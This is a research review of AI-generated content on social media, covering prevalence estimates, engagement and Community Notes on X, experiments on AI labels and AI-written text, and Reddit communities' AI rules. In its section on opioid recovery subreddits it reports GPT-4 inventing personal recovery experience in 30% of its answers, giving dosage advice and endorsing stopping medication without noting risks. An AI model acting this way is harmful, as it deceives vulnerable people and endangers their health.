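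Detector errors matter more where AI content is rare. Pangram puts its false positive rate at 1 in 10,000, and if that is right, errors barely affect the table. If it instead wrongly flagged 1% of human posts, those mistakes would make up more than a fifth of flagged posts on Reddit, but only about 3% on LinkedIn, where around a quarter of scanned posts were flagged.

A Pew study reported by Fortune (2026) gives an idea of how large such errors can be. Pew gathered 10,000 web pages in July 2026 and found strong signs of AI writing in 10% of them, compared with about 2% in 2021. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so although earlier text generators may account for some of that 2%, much of it is probably human writing that looked artificial. That error is too small to explain the rise to 10%.

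Another detector company, Originality.ai, rated 53.7% of long LinkedIn posts as "likely AI" in January 2026. Its sample was 3,368 posts from 99 influential profiles, who may use AI more than ordinary members because they post so often. eWeek's *Study Reveals Over 50% of LinkedIn Posts Now Machine-Generated* describes an earlier estimate from the company, in which likely AI posts rose by 189% at the beginning of 2023 and then levelled off at about half. Both companies gain customers when people believe AI writing is widespread. They also define AI content differently, which may account for the whole difference between their 41% and 54% figures.

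For video, researchers have measured AI slop rather than AI content in general. According to Digital Watch's *YouTube enlists users to rate videos as AI slop*, about 21% of the first 500 videos that YouTube recommended to a new account were AI slop, and another 33% were repetitive, low-substance material of other kinds. The 21% excludes AI videos that the researchers considered good.

### Likes, notes and accusations

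Researchers have found that LinkedIn users who write with AI assistance get more response to their posts, although AI may not be the cause. On Reddit, researchers have looked more at how people react when they suspect AI. An early study of this kind, by Matatov and colleagues (2024), covered 140 art subreddits. According to the summary in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026), reactions to suspected AI use became increasingly contested and were often negative. Some members were more suspicious than the available evidence justified.

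That last finding limits what anyone can conclude about AI art from such reactions. A hostile comment under a painting shows that the commenter believed AI had made it, but a human may have painted it. Many members of art subreddits also make art themselves, so they have more reason than most people to resent an AI substitute.

Elmas's own study is newer evidence that suspicion has grown. He collected posts and comments from r/RealOrAI, where members judge together whether a picture, video or recording is real. Between May 2025 and April 2026, members became more inclined to call things AI, and the odds that they would misjudge a real item rose significantly. People who join such a subreddit are presumably more suspicious than most, but a YouGov poll suggests suspicion is common. Government Technology's *How likely are Americans to assume online content is fake/AI-generated?* reports that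 Americans who are unsure about something online are six times as likely to assume it is fake as real.

Likes show a different pattern from comments. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) examined posts on X that had attracted Community Notes, which volunteers write to add context to posts they consider misleading. X displays a note only once enough raters from different political sides agree about it. From about 1.8 million notes written between January 2021 and January 2026, the researchers kept 66,135 about images and 86,131 about videos. They then sorted the posts into AI-generated material, edited material, and real footage with a false caption, using keywords in the notes and an AI model, Gemma 3, that looked at the post, the note and the picture or video. When the researchers checked 600 cases by hand, they agreed with the label for 91% of the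 AI images and 87% of the AI videos.

To find out which group spread most, the researchers added up each post's likes, reposts and replies and counted the top 1% each month as viral. They then divided each group's share of viral posts by its share of all posts. A result of 1 means that a group goes viral as often as its size would predict. AI images averaged 1.56. For example, if 16% of all images were AI-generated, about 25% of the viral images would be.

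| | AI-generated | Edited | Real, with false caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral share relative to size, images | 1.56 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Viral share relative to size, videos | 1.25 | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| Median hours until the first note, images | 11.7 | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| Median hours until the first note, videos | 11.3 | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| Posts with a note that raters agreed on, images | 31% | 30% | 28% |
| Posts with a note that raters agreed on, videos | 36% | 30% | 30% |

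People responded to the AI posts mostly by liking them. Chrysidis and colleagues scored each post by adding its reposts and replies, each measured against that month's average, and subtracting twice its likes. A low score means that people liked a post without reposting or replying to it much. AI posts scored lower than falsely captioned ones, which tend to start arguments.

Every post in the collection had a note calling it misleading, so the AI images are compared only with other images flagged the same way. The collection leaves out harmless AI images that nobody annotated, as well as ordinary human photographs. AI posts that do badly are also less likely to be included, because a post that few people see is unlikely to get a note.

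The researchers also counted mentions of AI. Note writers mentioned AI, or a particular AI tool, in about 11% of notes. Posters did so in under 1% of posts, although the researchers classed about 14% of the posts as AI-generated. Posters therefore rarely disclosed that they had used AI. But these figures exaggerate the gap, because a poster who admits that AI made a picture misleads fewer people and is less likely to get a note in the first place. Some of the 11% are also not accusations, since note writers often link to an answer from Grok, X's chatbot, or from ChatGPT as evidence about something else.

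### Why the answers and the clicks differ

According to the CNET survey, 11% of US social media users find AI content useful or entertaining. On X, misleading AI images are more likely than other misleading images to go viral. One reason for the difference is that people don't act on what they tell pollsters they want. Half of CNET's respondents wanted better labels, but only 30% said they looked for labels when checking whether something was real. A quarter did nothing to check, and 5% used deepfake detection tools. These figures are self-reported, so they probably overstate how much people check.

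Another reason is that many people don't realise AI made what they are liking. Elmas cites an online game with over 12,500 players in which people identified AI images only slightly more often than chance. Even on r/RealOrAI, where members discuss the evidence, the group is correct about 72% of the time. On X, the typical AI image had been up for nearly 12 hours before anyone wrote a note about it, and most of the likes may have arrived by then. For about two thirds of the AI posts, raters never agreed on a note, so X never displayed one.

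Failure to recognise AI can't fully explain the results from X, though. If people took every AI image for a photograph, AI images should have done about as well as real photographs with false captions, but they did considerably better. This may be because AI can produce a striking picture of an event that nobody photographed. People also knowingly enjoy AI content. In Li and Banks's study, some people praised videos while calling them slop.

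Pollsters and platforms may also be counting different people. If 11% of US social media users like AI content, that is still tens of millions of people, easily enough to make a video popular. X has no public dislike count, so people who disapprove mostly scroll past and aren't counted. Consistent with this, Meltwater found that 40% of TikTok posts about AI video were positive, while Reddit had the highest negative share, at 21%. Many people who like AI video seem to be on TikTok and many who dislike it on Reddit, but Meltwater analysed only what people wrote, and most viewers write nothing. None of these researchers polled the same people whose clicks they counted, so we don't know how much of the gap between survey answers and behaviour comes from counting different people.

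Part of the contradiction also disappears when survey questions are specific. More than half of respondents in the seven-country poll accepted AI in entertainment, and entertainment is what people mainly look for in a feed. In Sprout Social's *Q1 2026 Pulse Survey Analysis* (2026), 30% of respondents named humour or entertainment as the main thing that makes them stop scrolling, and 17% named the creator's personality. A person who objects to AI news reports and then likes an AI video of a cat is not being inconsistent. False images of real events are harder to explain this way, because most people say they fear them, yet they do very well on X.

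Feeds may also promote AI content to people who don't want it. The best evidence for this is the test with a new YouTube account, in which a fifth of the recommendations were slop even though the account had no viewing history. YouTube had presumably learned from other viewers that such videos hold attention, so its recommendations still depend on some people being willing to watch. Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI 'Slop'* (2026) notes that some AI channels earn millions a year from views while users complain in the comments. The complaints don't necessarily reduce the earnings, since a person may watch a whole video before writing an angry comment.

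The results from X don't show how much its feed contributed to the popularity of AI images. Chrysidis and colleagues collected each post's view count but did not divide likes and reposts by it. An AI image that X showed to twice as many people would look more popular even if each viewer was no more likely to like or repost it.

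## What experiments show about AI text and AI labels

Polls and likes can't show whether people reject an AI post because of what it says or because AI wrote it. The reason matters to anyone writing a rule. If readers dislike AI posts because they are bland or wrong, a moderator can judge each post by its quality, and complaints should fade as models improve. If readers dislike them because no person wrote them, better models won't help, and an honest label will put people off a post they might otherwise have enjoyed.

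Researchers can separate the effect of AI text from the effect of an AI label by varying a text's true author and its stated author independently. Some readers get a human text described as human-written, while others get the same text described as AI-written. Two more groups get an AI text, one with each description. The difference in ratings between AI and human texts with the same description is the effect of the content. The difference in ratings of the same text under different descriptions is the effect of the label. An experiment that uses only truthful descriptions measures the two effects added together, so a result of zero could mean that neither has any effect or that they cancel out.

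### Sympathy and advice under true and false labels

Yin, Jia and Wakslak found two effects that cancelled each other out in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024). Participants described an emotionally difficult situation they had been through. Either Microsoft's Bing Chat or another person replied, and the researchers told participants, sometimes falsely, that the reply came from AI or from a human. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed that a reply came from AI. Wakslak described the two effects as similar in size in a news release from USC (2024), the researchers' university. People who got accurate labels felt equally heard by AI and by humans, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

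The AI replies did well partly because they kept to emotional support, while the human replies contained more practical suggestions. The people who wrote the human replies had no training, so the comparison is closer to a forum, where anyone may answer, than to counselling. Participants who already felt positive about AI marked replies down less for being labelled as AI.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, looked for the same penalty in advice to a friend facing a breakup. They collected 50 pieces of advice written by people and 50 written by GPT-4, and recruited 931 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read five texts and was told that all five came from humans, that all five came from AI, or nothing about their source. Participants rated how satisfied they would be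 with the advice, from 1 to 5. The researchers had predicted that only the label would affect the ratings.

| True author | Described as human | No description | Described as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

GPT-4's advice scored 0.39 to 0.49 points higher than human advice with the same label, an overall effect of 0.41 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small to medium. Labelling advice as AI rather than human lowered its score by 0.22 points for GPT-4's advice and 0.12 for human advice. This label effect missed the significance threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set in advance (p = 0.038), so their prediction failed. The label penalty also did not cancel out GPT-4's advantage this time. When both were labelled truthfully, GPT-4's advice scored 3.91 and human advice 3.64. In a second experiment, 500 people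 also favoured GPT-4's advice, and there was little evidence of a label penalty.

A small penalty may still exist. All the differences in the table go in the expected direction, and a small effect would have been hard to detect because the final sample was 641 people instead of the planned minimum of 900. Most of the lost participants (288) couldn't correctly recall their instructions, including what the researchers had said about the author. The setting may also explain part of the difference from Yin and colleagues' earlier result. Their participants had confided something painful and then learned that a machine had answered, whereas Festor and colleagues' participants rated advice about somebody else's relationship.

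The GPT-4 texts were also unusual, because the researchers who originally collected them had told the model to sound human, and Festor and colleagues picked the 50 that an earlier panel had found most human. The moderators who complained of general, hedged answers were reading text that people had probably pasted in with much less care. Participants rated even these selected texts higher than human advice only on some measures, such as recognising the friend's feelings and wanting to help, and not on seeming to have had similar emotions or experiences.

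Festor and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and colleagues (2024) in which readers found human-written stories more empathic than AI stories, regardless of who they thought had written them. The effect of the text itself therefore depends on the kind of writing, so results about advice may not apply to a fiction subreddit.

### What a label does to a social post

AI labels can greatly reduce engagement on social media. *AI labels reduce social media engagement* (Sørensen) describes two online experiments that Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer of Copenhagen Business School published in 2026. Almost 700 participants saw otherwise identical posts labeled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. For emotional posts, such as a travel influencer's picture of a sunset, the "AI-generated" label lowered emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points and the "AI-enhanced" label lowered it by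 24. For informative posts, such as an explanation of a product, the drops were 27 and 13 points.

Wessel attributes the difference to people's expectation that a real person is behind an emotional post. That fits with moderators' concern about human connection and their greater tolerance of AI polishing than of AI authorship. The researchers also tried showing the label only after people had seen an emotional post, which reduced the penalty by about 13 points for AI-enhanced posts but made no difference for AI-generated ones. Wessel suggests that people may feel deceived when they learn late that AI generated the whole post.

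These results don't show that using AI reduces a poster's overall engagement, because every participant saw the same content. An AI-written post might start from a higher level, as GPT-4's advice did.

In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024) analysed how audiences responded to TikTok posts before and after the company made disclosure of AI content mandatory, and ran online experiments. They found that disclosure reduced engagement. Creators who declare their use of AI may make different videos from those who don't, so the TikTok data alone would be hard to interpret. The experiments give stronger evidence that the label caused the drop, because the researchers controlled the disclosure.

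Experiments have had mixed results on whether labels also make people believe a post less. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and the UK. People rated headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or AI had written them. Participants assumed the label meant that AI had done all the work, not that the headline was false. Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, tested labels on accurate and inaccurate social media information and found no significant effect on perceived accuracy or credibility.

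If readers take any AI label to mean full automation, as Altay and Gilardi suggest, an r/AskHistorians expert who declares a ChatGPT translation may lose credibility for historical work that ChatGPT had no part in. A more precise label helped in the Copenhagen experiments, where "AI-enhanced" had about half the negative effect of "AI-generated". *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found no such benefit. In its first experiment, 1,050 participants rated advice labeled "human" as more reliable than advice labeled "AI" by 0.28 standard deviations, and more reliable than advice labeled "human + AI" by 0.29. People may be less forgiving of AI in medical advice than in sunset images, since bad medical advice can hurt them. The labels had no effect on how easy people found the advice to understand.

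Labels also affect posts that don't have one. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed Instagram-style posts, some with AI labels, to people in Germany. Seeing labelled images made the unlabelled ones seem slightly more authentic, an effect about a fifth the size of the label's direct effect. On X, where posters rarely disclose using AI, this would give undeclared AI images a small advantage.

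Suspicion that AI wrote a text can lower readers' trust as a label does, even when a human wrote it. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2019) on Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by humans. Readers trusted a profile less if they thought AI had helped write it, but only when they believed the set included both human and AI profiles. Readers who thought every profile was AI-generated did not trust them less. Most online communities today contain a mixture of human and AI content.

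The LinkedIn experiment used no labels and didn't mention AI at first, so it isolates the effect of the content. The researchers took six real posts from before 2020 and had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Gemma 3, rewrite each one using four instructions. Each of the 214 participants rated one original and three rewritten posts. On a five-point scale, the average difference between originals and rewrites was 0.016 points for trustworthiness and 0.013 for transparency, both indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error rules out an average difference in trustworthiness much above a tenth of a point.

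Participants then guessed which posts AI had altered. They recognised 67% of the human posts but only 43% of the altered ones, mainly because they assumed a post was human when in doubt. Telling the models not to sound like AI didn't make the posts harder to spot, and participants recognised 45% of them, compared with 39% of the posts altered with the instruction "Refine this post."

Participants who said they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI tended to rate the AI-altered posts lower than the originals. This is only a correlation, and these readers may have disliked the style regardless of who they thought had written it.

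The most worrying result for moderators is that participants rated posts as more trustworthy and more transparent when the models had been told to add an idea that was not in the original than when the models had only refined it. The difference was about a quarter of a point on each scale, although no human author had supplied or checked the new idea. A poster who lets a chatbot fill in the details may gain credibility for claims that nobody has verified. The experiment used only six original posts, all in the style of LinkedIn, so it can't show how often this happens elsewhere.

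### What AI tools do to a conversation

Experiments on single posts leave out replies, which are most of what people write on Reddit. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), Møller, Romero and colleagues built a discussion site with Reddit-style threads and recruited 680 people, representative of the US population, through Prolific in January 2025. They split participants into 136 groups of five, and each group discussed three topics for ten minutes each, in random order: whether cats are smarter than dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. The opening posts came from real Reddit threads.

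Some groups had no AI and served as the control. In the others, all five members had the same tool, which ran on GPT-4o:

- Chat was an assistant in a sidebar that members could ask anything, up to eight times per topic.
- Conversation Starter offered ideas for how to respond to a comment.
- Feedback suggested improvements to a draft.
- Suggestions wrote three ready-made replies, one agreeing, one neutral and one disagreeing.

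Comments were longer with all four tools, averaging 28.6 words in the Chat groups and 18.8 in the control groups. Before and after the session, participants rated on a five-point scale whether AI suggestions could make them more likely to join online discussions. Agreement rose by about 0.4 points more in the Chat groups than in the control groups. The rise with Suggestions was about 0.26 points, at the edge of statistical significance, and the other two tools had no clear effect. Conversation Starter spread the comments more evenly among the five members, and comments written with its help had about 35% higher odds of getting a reply.

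Participants in the Chat and Conversation Starter groups found others' comments less informative and lower in quality than participants in the control groups did. Dislikes rose with all four tools, although Suggestions also attracted more "love" reactions. Afterwards, participants rated the replies to their own comments and said whether they thought each of the other members had used AI.

| Group | Members who used the tool | Members suspected of using AI | Rating of replies, compared with control |
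|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No tool | 13.8% | |
| Chat | 94.4% | 38.9% | −0.18 |
| Conversation Starter | 71.7% | 37.7% | −0.29 |
| Feedback | 74.8% | 39.1% | −0.09 |
| Suggestions | 64.3% | 43.6% | +0.07 |

The last column uses a five-point scale and adjusts for differences in age, gender, education, employment and party. Only the fall for Conversation Starter is statistically significant in that column, although a simpler comparison also found significantly lower ratings for Chat and Feedback. Conversation Starter therefore helped people get replies, but they valued those replies less.

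Participants often misjudged who had used AI. In the control groups, which had no AI tool and were told not to use outside ones, they still suspected about one member in seven. In the groups with Chat, nearly everyone used the AI at least once, but fewer than four in ten were suspected. Many of these users did little that others could have noticed, since only 13% to 16% of the comments in those groups overlapped directly with the assistant's text. About a quarter of the questions to the assistant were requests to check facts.

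Møller and colleagues conclude that AI has a negative spill-over effect on conversation, lowering the quality of later replies in a thread, even from people who aren't using it. A long, generic comment might give the next person little to respond to, and someone who suspects that a machine wrote it may not bother to write a careful answer. But the experiment is weak evidence that AI affects the replies of people who aren't using it, because the lower ratings combine replies that people wrote alone with replies that AI helped with. The AI-assisted replies might account for the whole drop. A better test would give the tool to two or three members of a group and look only at what the others wrote.

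The experiment also can't separate the effect of AI text from the effect of believing that AI was used. The comments weren't labelled, but everyone in the AI groups had an AI tool and so knew that the site offered one. Much of the extra suspicion may come from that knowledge, which may also have lowered the ratings they gave, just as belief in a mixture lowered trust in the Airbnb profiles. Suggestions came closest to writing comments for people, so it should have had the worst ratings if AI wording alone were the problem. Its users did attract the most suspicion, but others rated their replies no worse than the control groups' replies.

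In written comments after the session, 34 participants called the AI's output too generic, and many wanted it to sound more like them. Most would still use such tools on a real platform. Møller and colleagues recommend clear labels for text that people copy directly from AI, but think text may not need a label if people took inspiration from an AI suggestion or revised an AI draft.

*AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that added AI summaries to simulated social media feeds. People wrote better comments but engaged less, which is almost the reverse of what Møller and colleagues found. One explanation is that the tools in the earlier experiment helped write the discussion, while the summaries left that to the participants.

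### AI replies in opioid recovery communities

In some communities, the content of a reply depends on who wrote it. *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, the study of opioid recovery subreddits, gives an example. The researchers took 17,341 pre-ChatGPT requests for support from five subreddits and had GPT-4 answer each one. They collected the communities' written rules and inferred unwritten expectations from earlier research and from comments that members had voted up or down. A second language model, Llama 3, judged whether each answer met each expectation, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgements. The table gives the results for the written expectations.

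| Written rule | GPT-4 answers that followed it |
|---|---|
| No self-promotion or marketing | 99% |
| No trading of money, drugs or medication | 96% |
| Respect anonymity | 94% |
| Combat stigma | 71% |
| No prescriptive advice, such as doses | 65% |
| Give the kind of support the person needs | 60% |

GPT-4 did best on rules against things an AI model is unlikely to do anyway. It did worst where it had to understand the person's situation. It recommended medication to someone who had asked about recovering without it, and told someone in withdrawal to do push-ups every morning with no information about whether they could. It also had trouble with unwritten expectations. Only 5% of its answers cited or referred to credible sources, and those that did were often vague, mentioning research in a "reputed journal" without naming it.

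Three of the researchers, who had clinical expertise in substance use, then looked for problems in 50 of the answers, including those that appeared to meet the communities' expectations. Members value replies from people who have been through recovery, and GPT-4 invented such experience in 30% of its answers. In one, it wrote, "I have been through the process of quitting subs myself", referring to Suboxone, a medication for opioid addiction. In another, it based dosage advice on an invented first dose. Members also expect replies to validate people's feelings, and some answers did this by agreeing with someone who wanted to stop their medication, without mentioning the risks. Answers often gave one sentence of sympathy, followed by a list of instructions.

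The invented experience shows a limit of the two-by-two design. "I have been through this" is true from a person in recovery, and may be the most useful part of the reply, but it is false from GPT-4. A reader who values the sentence less on learning that AI wrote it has learned that it is false, so the drop in rating is not simply prejudice against AI. Part of the label penalty for sympathetic messages may have the same cause, because a message that claims to share somebody's pain is misleading if its author feels none.

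No written rule in the table forbids a made-up story without dosage advice, so moderators can hardly act on such a reply without knowing who wrote it.

The percentages need a human comparison, but the researchers did not have Llama 3 score members' own replies in the same way. Many of those replies presumably offer doses and cite no sources too. The researchers used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models might invent fewer personal histories or ask more questions before giving advice. No member of the five subreddits read the answers, so the study identifies risks but does not measure harm.

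### Paid strangers and regular members

Newer models would probably change the results about AI text more than the results about labels. Yin and colleagues used Bing Chat, Festor and colleagues used GPT-4, and Møller and colleagues used GPT-4o, all well behind today's models. Participants found AI comments generic in January 2025, but readers might rate comments from a model released this year higher. A label has the same wording whichever model wrote the text, though people's reactions to it may change as they get used to AI.

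Most participants were strangers who met for under an hour and took part for money. Møller and colleagues paid $9.50 for a session of about 45 minutes. Those participants had no reputation to protect and would have lost their payment by leaving a dull discussion. Members of a real subreddit can leave whenever they like, so generic comments may do more damage there, though moderators and long-standing customs may limit it. Someone who has read a member's posts for years may not care that AI tidied up the latest one, or may feel more betrayed than a stranger would. Researchers did reach real members of r/changemyview, but they deceived them by posting undisclosed AI comments.

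Experiments can also exaggerate the effect of labels, because researchers make sure participants see them. Festor and colleagues repeated the description of the author three times, and nearly a third of participants still failed the question about their instructions. Wessel says many platforms design their AI labels to be easy to overlook, so a label in a real feed may have much less effect than one in the Copenhagen experiments.

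Ratings may also be a poor guide to where people go for conversation. In most of these experiments, the researchers decided who received an AI text. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* gave participants a choice between a human and AI, and they tended to choose the human even though they rated the AI's responses more highly. Festor and colleagues describe a similar result by Rubin and colleagues (2025), whose participants were willing to wait much longer to get a human reply instead of an immediate one from AI. A support forum full of AI replies that score well in blind tests could therefore still lose the members who came to hear from other people.

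## What rules communities and platforms have written

Unlike the people in those experiments, subreddit moderators have a say over what others can post. Reddit displays each subreddit's rules in a standard place, so researchers can collect them in bulk and count how many mention AI.

For *AI Rules?*, Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025) crawled Reddit in July 2023 and November 2024, each time saving the rules of over 330,000 public communities with more than ten subscribers. To measure change, they compared only the 227,737 mainly English-language subreddits that appeared in both crawls, so that new and vanished subreddits could not distort the result.

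| | July 2023 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Subreddits with any published rules | 66,505 (29.2%) | 71,862 (31.6%) |
| Subreddits with an AI rule | 1,348 (0.6%) | 2,808 (1.2%) |
| AI rule, among the largest 1% | 192 (8.4%) | 390 (17.1%) |

The number of subreddits with AI rules doubled while the number with any rules grew by 8%, so the increase was not just part of a general growth in rules. Larger subreddits were much more likely to have an AI rule. About 1,750 of the 2,808 subreddits with one were in the largest tenth. In the whole November 2024 crawl, the median subreddit with an AI rule had 5,783 subscribers, compared with 354 for those with only other rules and 90 for those with none. Among subreddits of similar size, newer ones were slightly more likely to have an AI rule.

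### How the researchers found the rules

There were too many subreddits for the researchers to read all the rules themselves, so they had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, decide whether each subreddit had a rule explicitly governing AI tools or their output. Two of the researchers first answered the same question for 100 subreddits. The model's answers had an agreement score of 0.7 with theirs, where 1 is perfect, which they considered too low. They added examples of the model's mistakes to its instructions, and after three rounds the score reached 0.95.

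In one of those cases, the model counted r/MealPrepSunday's ban on bots as an AI rule, but the researchers didn't, because bots don't necessarily use AI. They also excluded limits on posts about AI, such as a rule confining the subject to weekends, but they counted bans on deepfakes and on AI-run accounts. The researchers drew the 100 subreddits from those whose rules contained AI-related keywords, so the test is better evidence that the model could reject false matches than that it would find rules with unusual wording.

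For their interview study, Lloyd and colleagues searched the text of the rules in the 2023 crawl and reported that 4% of subreddits, and 20% of the largest 1%, had a rule about AI. AI rules did not become rarer after that, although the 2023 figures are much higher than those from November 2024.

The figures differ partly because they use different denominators. The text search covered 87,596 English-language subreddits that had rules, whereas the later percentages are shares of all 227,737 subreddits, most of which have no rules. Dividing the 1,348 subreddits by the 66,505 that had rules in 2023 gives 2.0%, still half the earlier figure. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the method, since a text search can also pick up rules about AI as a subject. The researchers who used it warned that it "may be imprecise", though it was good enough for choosing whom to interview.

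Leaving out subreddits without rules makes little difference among the largest ones, since 94% had some. But if the earlier figure refers to the largest 1% of the 87,596 subreddits, it covers only about 880. Those would be bigger on average than the 2,278 in the later comparison, and bigger subreddits are more likely to have AI rules.

### Which communities have AI rules

Lloyd and colleagues then looked at all 99,969 English-language subreddits that had rules in November 2024, including those missing from the first crawl. Of these, 4,251 had an AI rule. GPT-4o mini assigned each subreddit one of 28 topics and identified which of five broad purposes, such as social support, it served. The researchers report how common each topic and purpose is among subreddits with and without AI rules. The share of subreddits with an AI rule in each category can be calculated from those percentages.

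| Type of subreddit | Share with an AI rule |
|---|---|
| Art | 20% |
| Celebrities | 17% |
| Making or sharing a particular kind of content | 6% |
| Entertainment | 5% |
| All subreddits with published rules | 4% |
| Questions and answers on a topic | 4% |
| Social support | 2% |
| Humour | 1.5% |
| Towns and regions | 1% |
| Politics | 1% |

AI rules are most common in art subreddits, but four out of five art subreddits with published rules didn't have one. Subreddit size may explain some of the differences between types, because the comparison didn't account for subscriber numbers.

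Celebrity subreddits come second for a different reason. Their members mostly share photographs, and 77% of their AI rules mention "fakes", which on closer reading seems to mean heavily edited photos. A ban on such photos would make sense even without image generators, so some of these rules may have little to do with generative AI, although the researchers counted them because they cover it. Similarly, a subreddit for photographs that happen to look like Wes Anderson films requires real photos, but members need not have taken them.

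*Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* sorted 80 creative subreddits by their rules and found that some ban AI work entirely, some accept it on conditions, some are devoted to it, and some don't mention it. The conditions include a limit of one AI post per user per week and a ban on arguing about whether AI art is art. r/midjourney accepts only pictures made with Midjourney. The study doesn't report how many subreddits are in each group, so it doesn't show which approach is most common.

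### What the rules say

The 4,251 subreddits had 4,458 AI rules between them. A larger model, GPT-4o, labelled each rule by its stance, the kind of content it covered and any reason stated. A rule could have more than one label, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Stance | Share of AI rules | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified ban | 55% | No AI-generated content of any kind |
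| Qualified ban | 24% | No AI fan art unless a person has substantially edited it |
| Permission on conditions | 19% | AI recipes are fine if you make the salsa and post a real photo |
| Disclosure | 18% | The title must say that AI made the art and name the service |
| AI required | 1% | Post only AI images |

An unqualified ban has no exceptions, but it may cover only one kind of content. A subreddit that bans AI images and has no rule about AI text falls into the first row, so the 55% figure overstates how many of these subreddits ban AI content altogether. The figure is also a share of AI rules, not subreddits, and represents about 2,460 rules. The crawl found 307,543 English-language subreddits at least a month old, so fewer than one in a hundred had such a ban.

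Almost all AI rules (97%) tell members what not to do, and 68% say what members must or may do. But in an earlier study of Reddit rules in general, Fiesler and colleagues found that the two kinds were about equally common. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that many moderators find it easier to ban AI than to work out when to allow it.

About 57% of the rules mention AI images or AI art and only 7% mention text, although the moderators in the interview study talked mainly about text. The researchers suspect this may be because AI images cause more disputes. Image-sharing subreddits also make up a large part of the sample, while the interviewed moderators ran several forums devoted to writing, history and argument. Most of the experiments on AI content and labels used text, so they are a poor guide to how members feel about AI images.

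The rules seldom give reasons. The most common are low quality (13%), inauthenticity (12%) and low effort (11%). Ethical objections appear in 3%. Inaccuracy appears in under 1%, as does the lack of a human author, which a hip-hop subreddit raises by stating that the music is human-made. At least 43% of the rules give no reason, and the share is higher if some rules give more than one. This does not show that few moderators care about accuracy or human contact, because a rule that reads "No AI" could come from any of the moderators who raised these concerns in interviews.

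Short rules also leave it unclear whether AI-assisted writing is allowed. About 54% of the rules refer to content that AI "generated" or "created", and only 16% mention AI assistance, editing or enhancement. A historian who uses ChatGPT to translate an answer can't tell from the rule "no AI-generated content" whether moderators would remove it.

### What a rule reveals about attitudes

Lloyd and colleagues caution that rules are "not a perfect proxy" for a community's values. Moderators tend to write a rule after something has gone wrong, so AI rules may appear where members have disagreed about AI, not necessarily where they dislike it most. The researchers use this to explain why few social support subreddits have AI rules, since their members may already agree that sympathy from a machine is unwelcome. A Cornell article by Stanley (2025), *Dataset reveals how Reddit communities are adapting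 to AI*, similarly suggests that close-knit groups rely on informal expectations where large ones need written rules. Nobody has tested either explanation, and these subreddits would have just as few AI rules if their members didn't mind AI.

Existing rules sometimes already cover problems with AI-generated content. Of the five opioid recovery subreddits in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, r/Suboxone has a rule that encourages members to disclose AI use. But a general rule against prescriptive advice, which GPT-4 often broke, would prohibit many chatbot replies. In politics subreddits, moderators who think of AI mainly as a tool for trolls may see no need to add to their rules against trolling.

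A rule written in response to AI may not mention it. r/painting and r/drawing prohibit low-effort questions such as "What style is this?" because people often suspect that the asker is collecting material to train AI models. These rules show hostility to AI companies, but a count of explicit rules on AI content would miss them.

Moderators may also have left their rules alone out of habit. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) traced subreddits' rules in archived pages up to July 2023. In the largest group, which had 634 subreddits, moderators typically adopted basic civility rules early and seldom changed them much. The study classified whole sets of rules, so a single added line about AI might not have counted as a change. Still, some subreddits probably have no AI rule because nobody has reviewed their rules for years. Others explain their expectations in a wiki or a discussion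 thread, which Lloyd and colleagues did not collect.

Where a rule exists, it may reflect the moderators' opinion more than the members'. Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022) point out in *What Makes Online Communities 'Better'?* that moderators almost always set rules without input from anyone else, so the ballot that led to r/CryptoCurrency's ban was unusual. In 2021 they asked 2,769 Reddit users how much say members should have in moderators' decisions, and moderators wanted their communities to be 56.7% less democratic than other members did. The survey came before ChatGPT and didn't cover AI, but there is little reason to think that moderators have become more willing to hold votes since then.

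Members can support rules that moderators impose. *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (2023) reports a survey of 798 users of that subreddit, in which support was high for the rules but low for the way moderators applied them. If the same is true of AI rules, counting them would be a reasonable guide to whether members want AI posts kept out, but a poor guide to whether they accept the removals. However, the survey covers only one subreddit, whose members chose a forum with strict rules about how to argue.

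The count also gives every subreddit the same weight, whether it has a dozen subscribers or 30 million. The figure for the largest 1% is closer to what most Reddit users encounter, and even there, five out of six had no AI rule in November 2024. The growth in rules is firmer evidence of attitudes than their overall number, because it shows that many more moderators had come to think a written rule was worth having. The 98.8% of subreddits without one could be any mix of communities that accept AI content, are indifferent to it, or disapprove of it without a written rule.

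These figures are two years old. If AI rules had kept doubling every 16 months, about half of the largest 1% of subreddits would have one today. But the pace may have slowed once the subreddits with the most trouble had adopted rules. Lloyd and colleagues also thought that some rules might disappear if AI use became normal or if bans drove members away.

### What 40 companies have written

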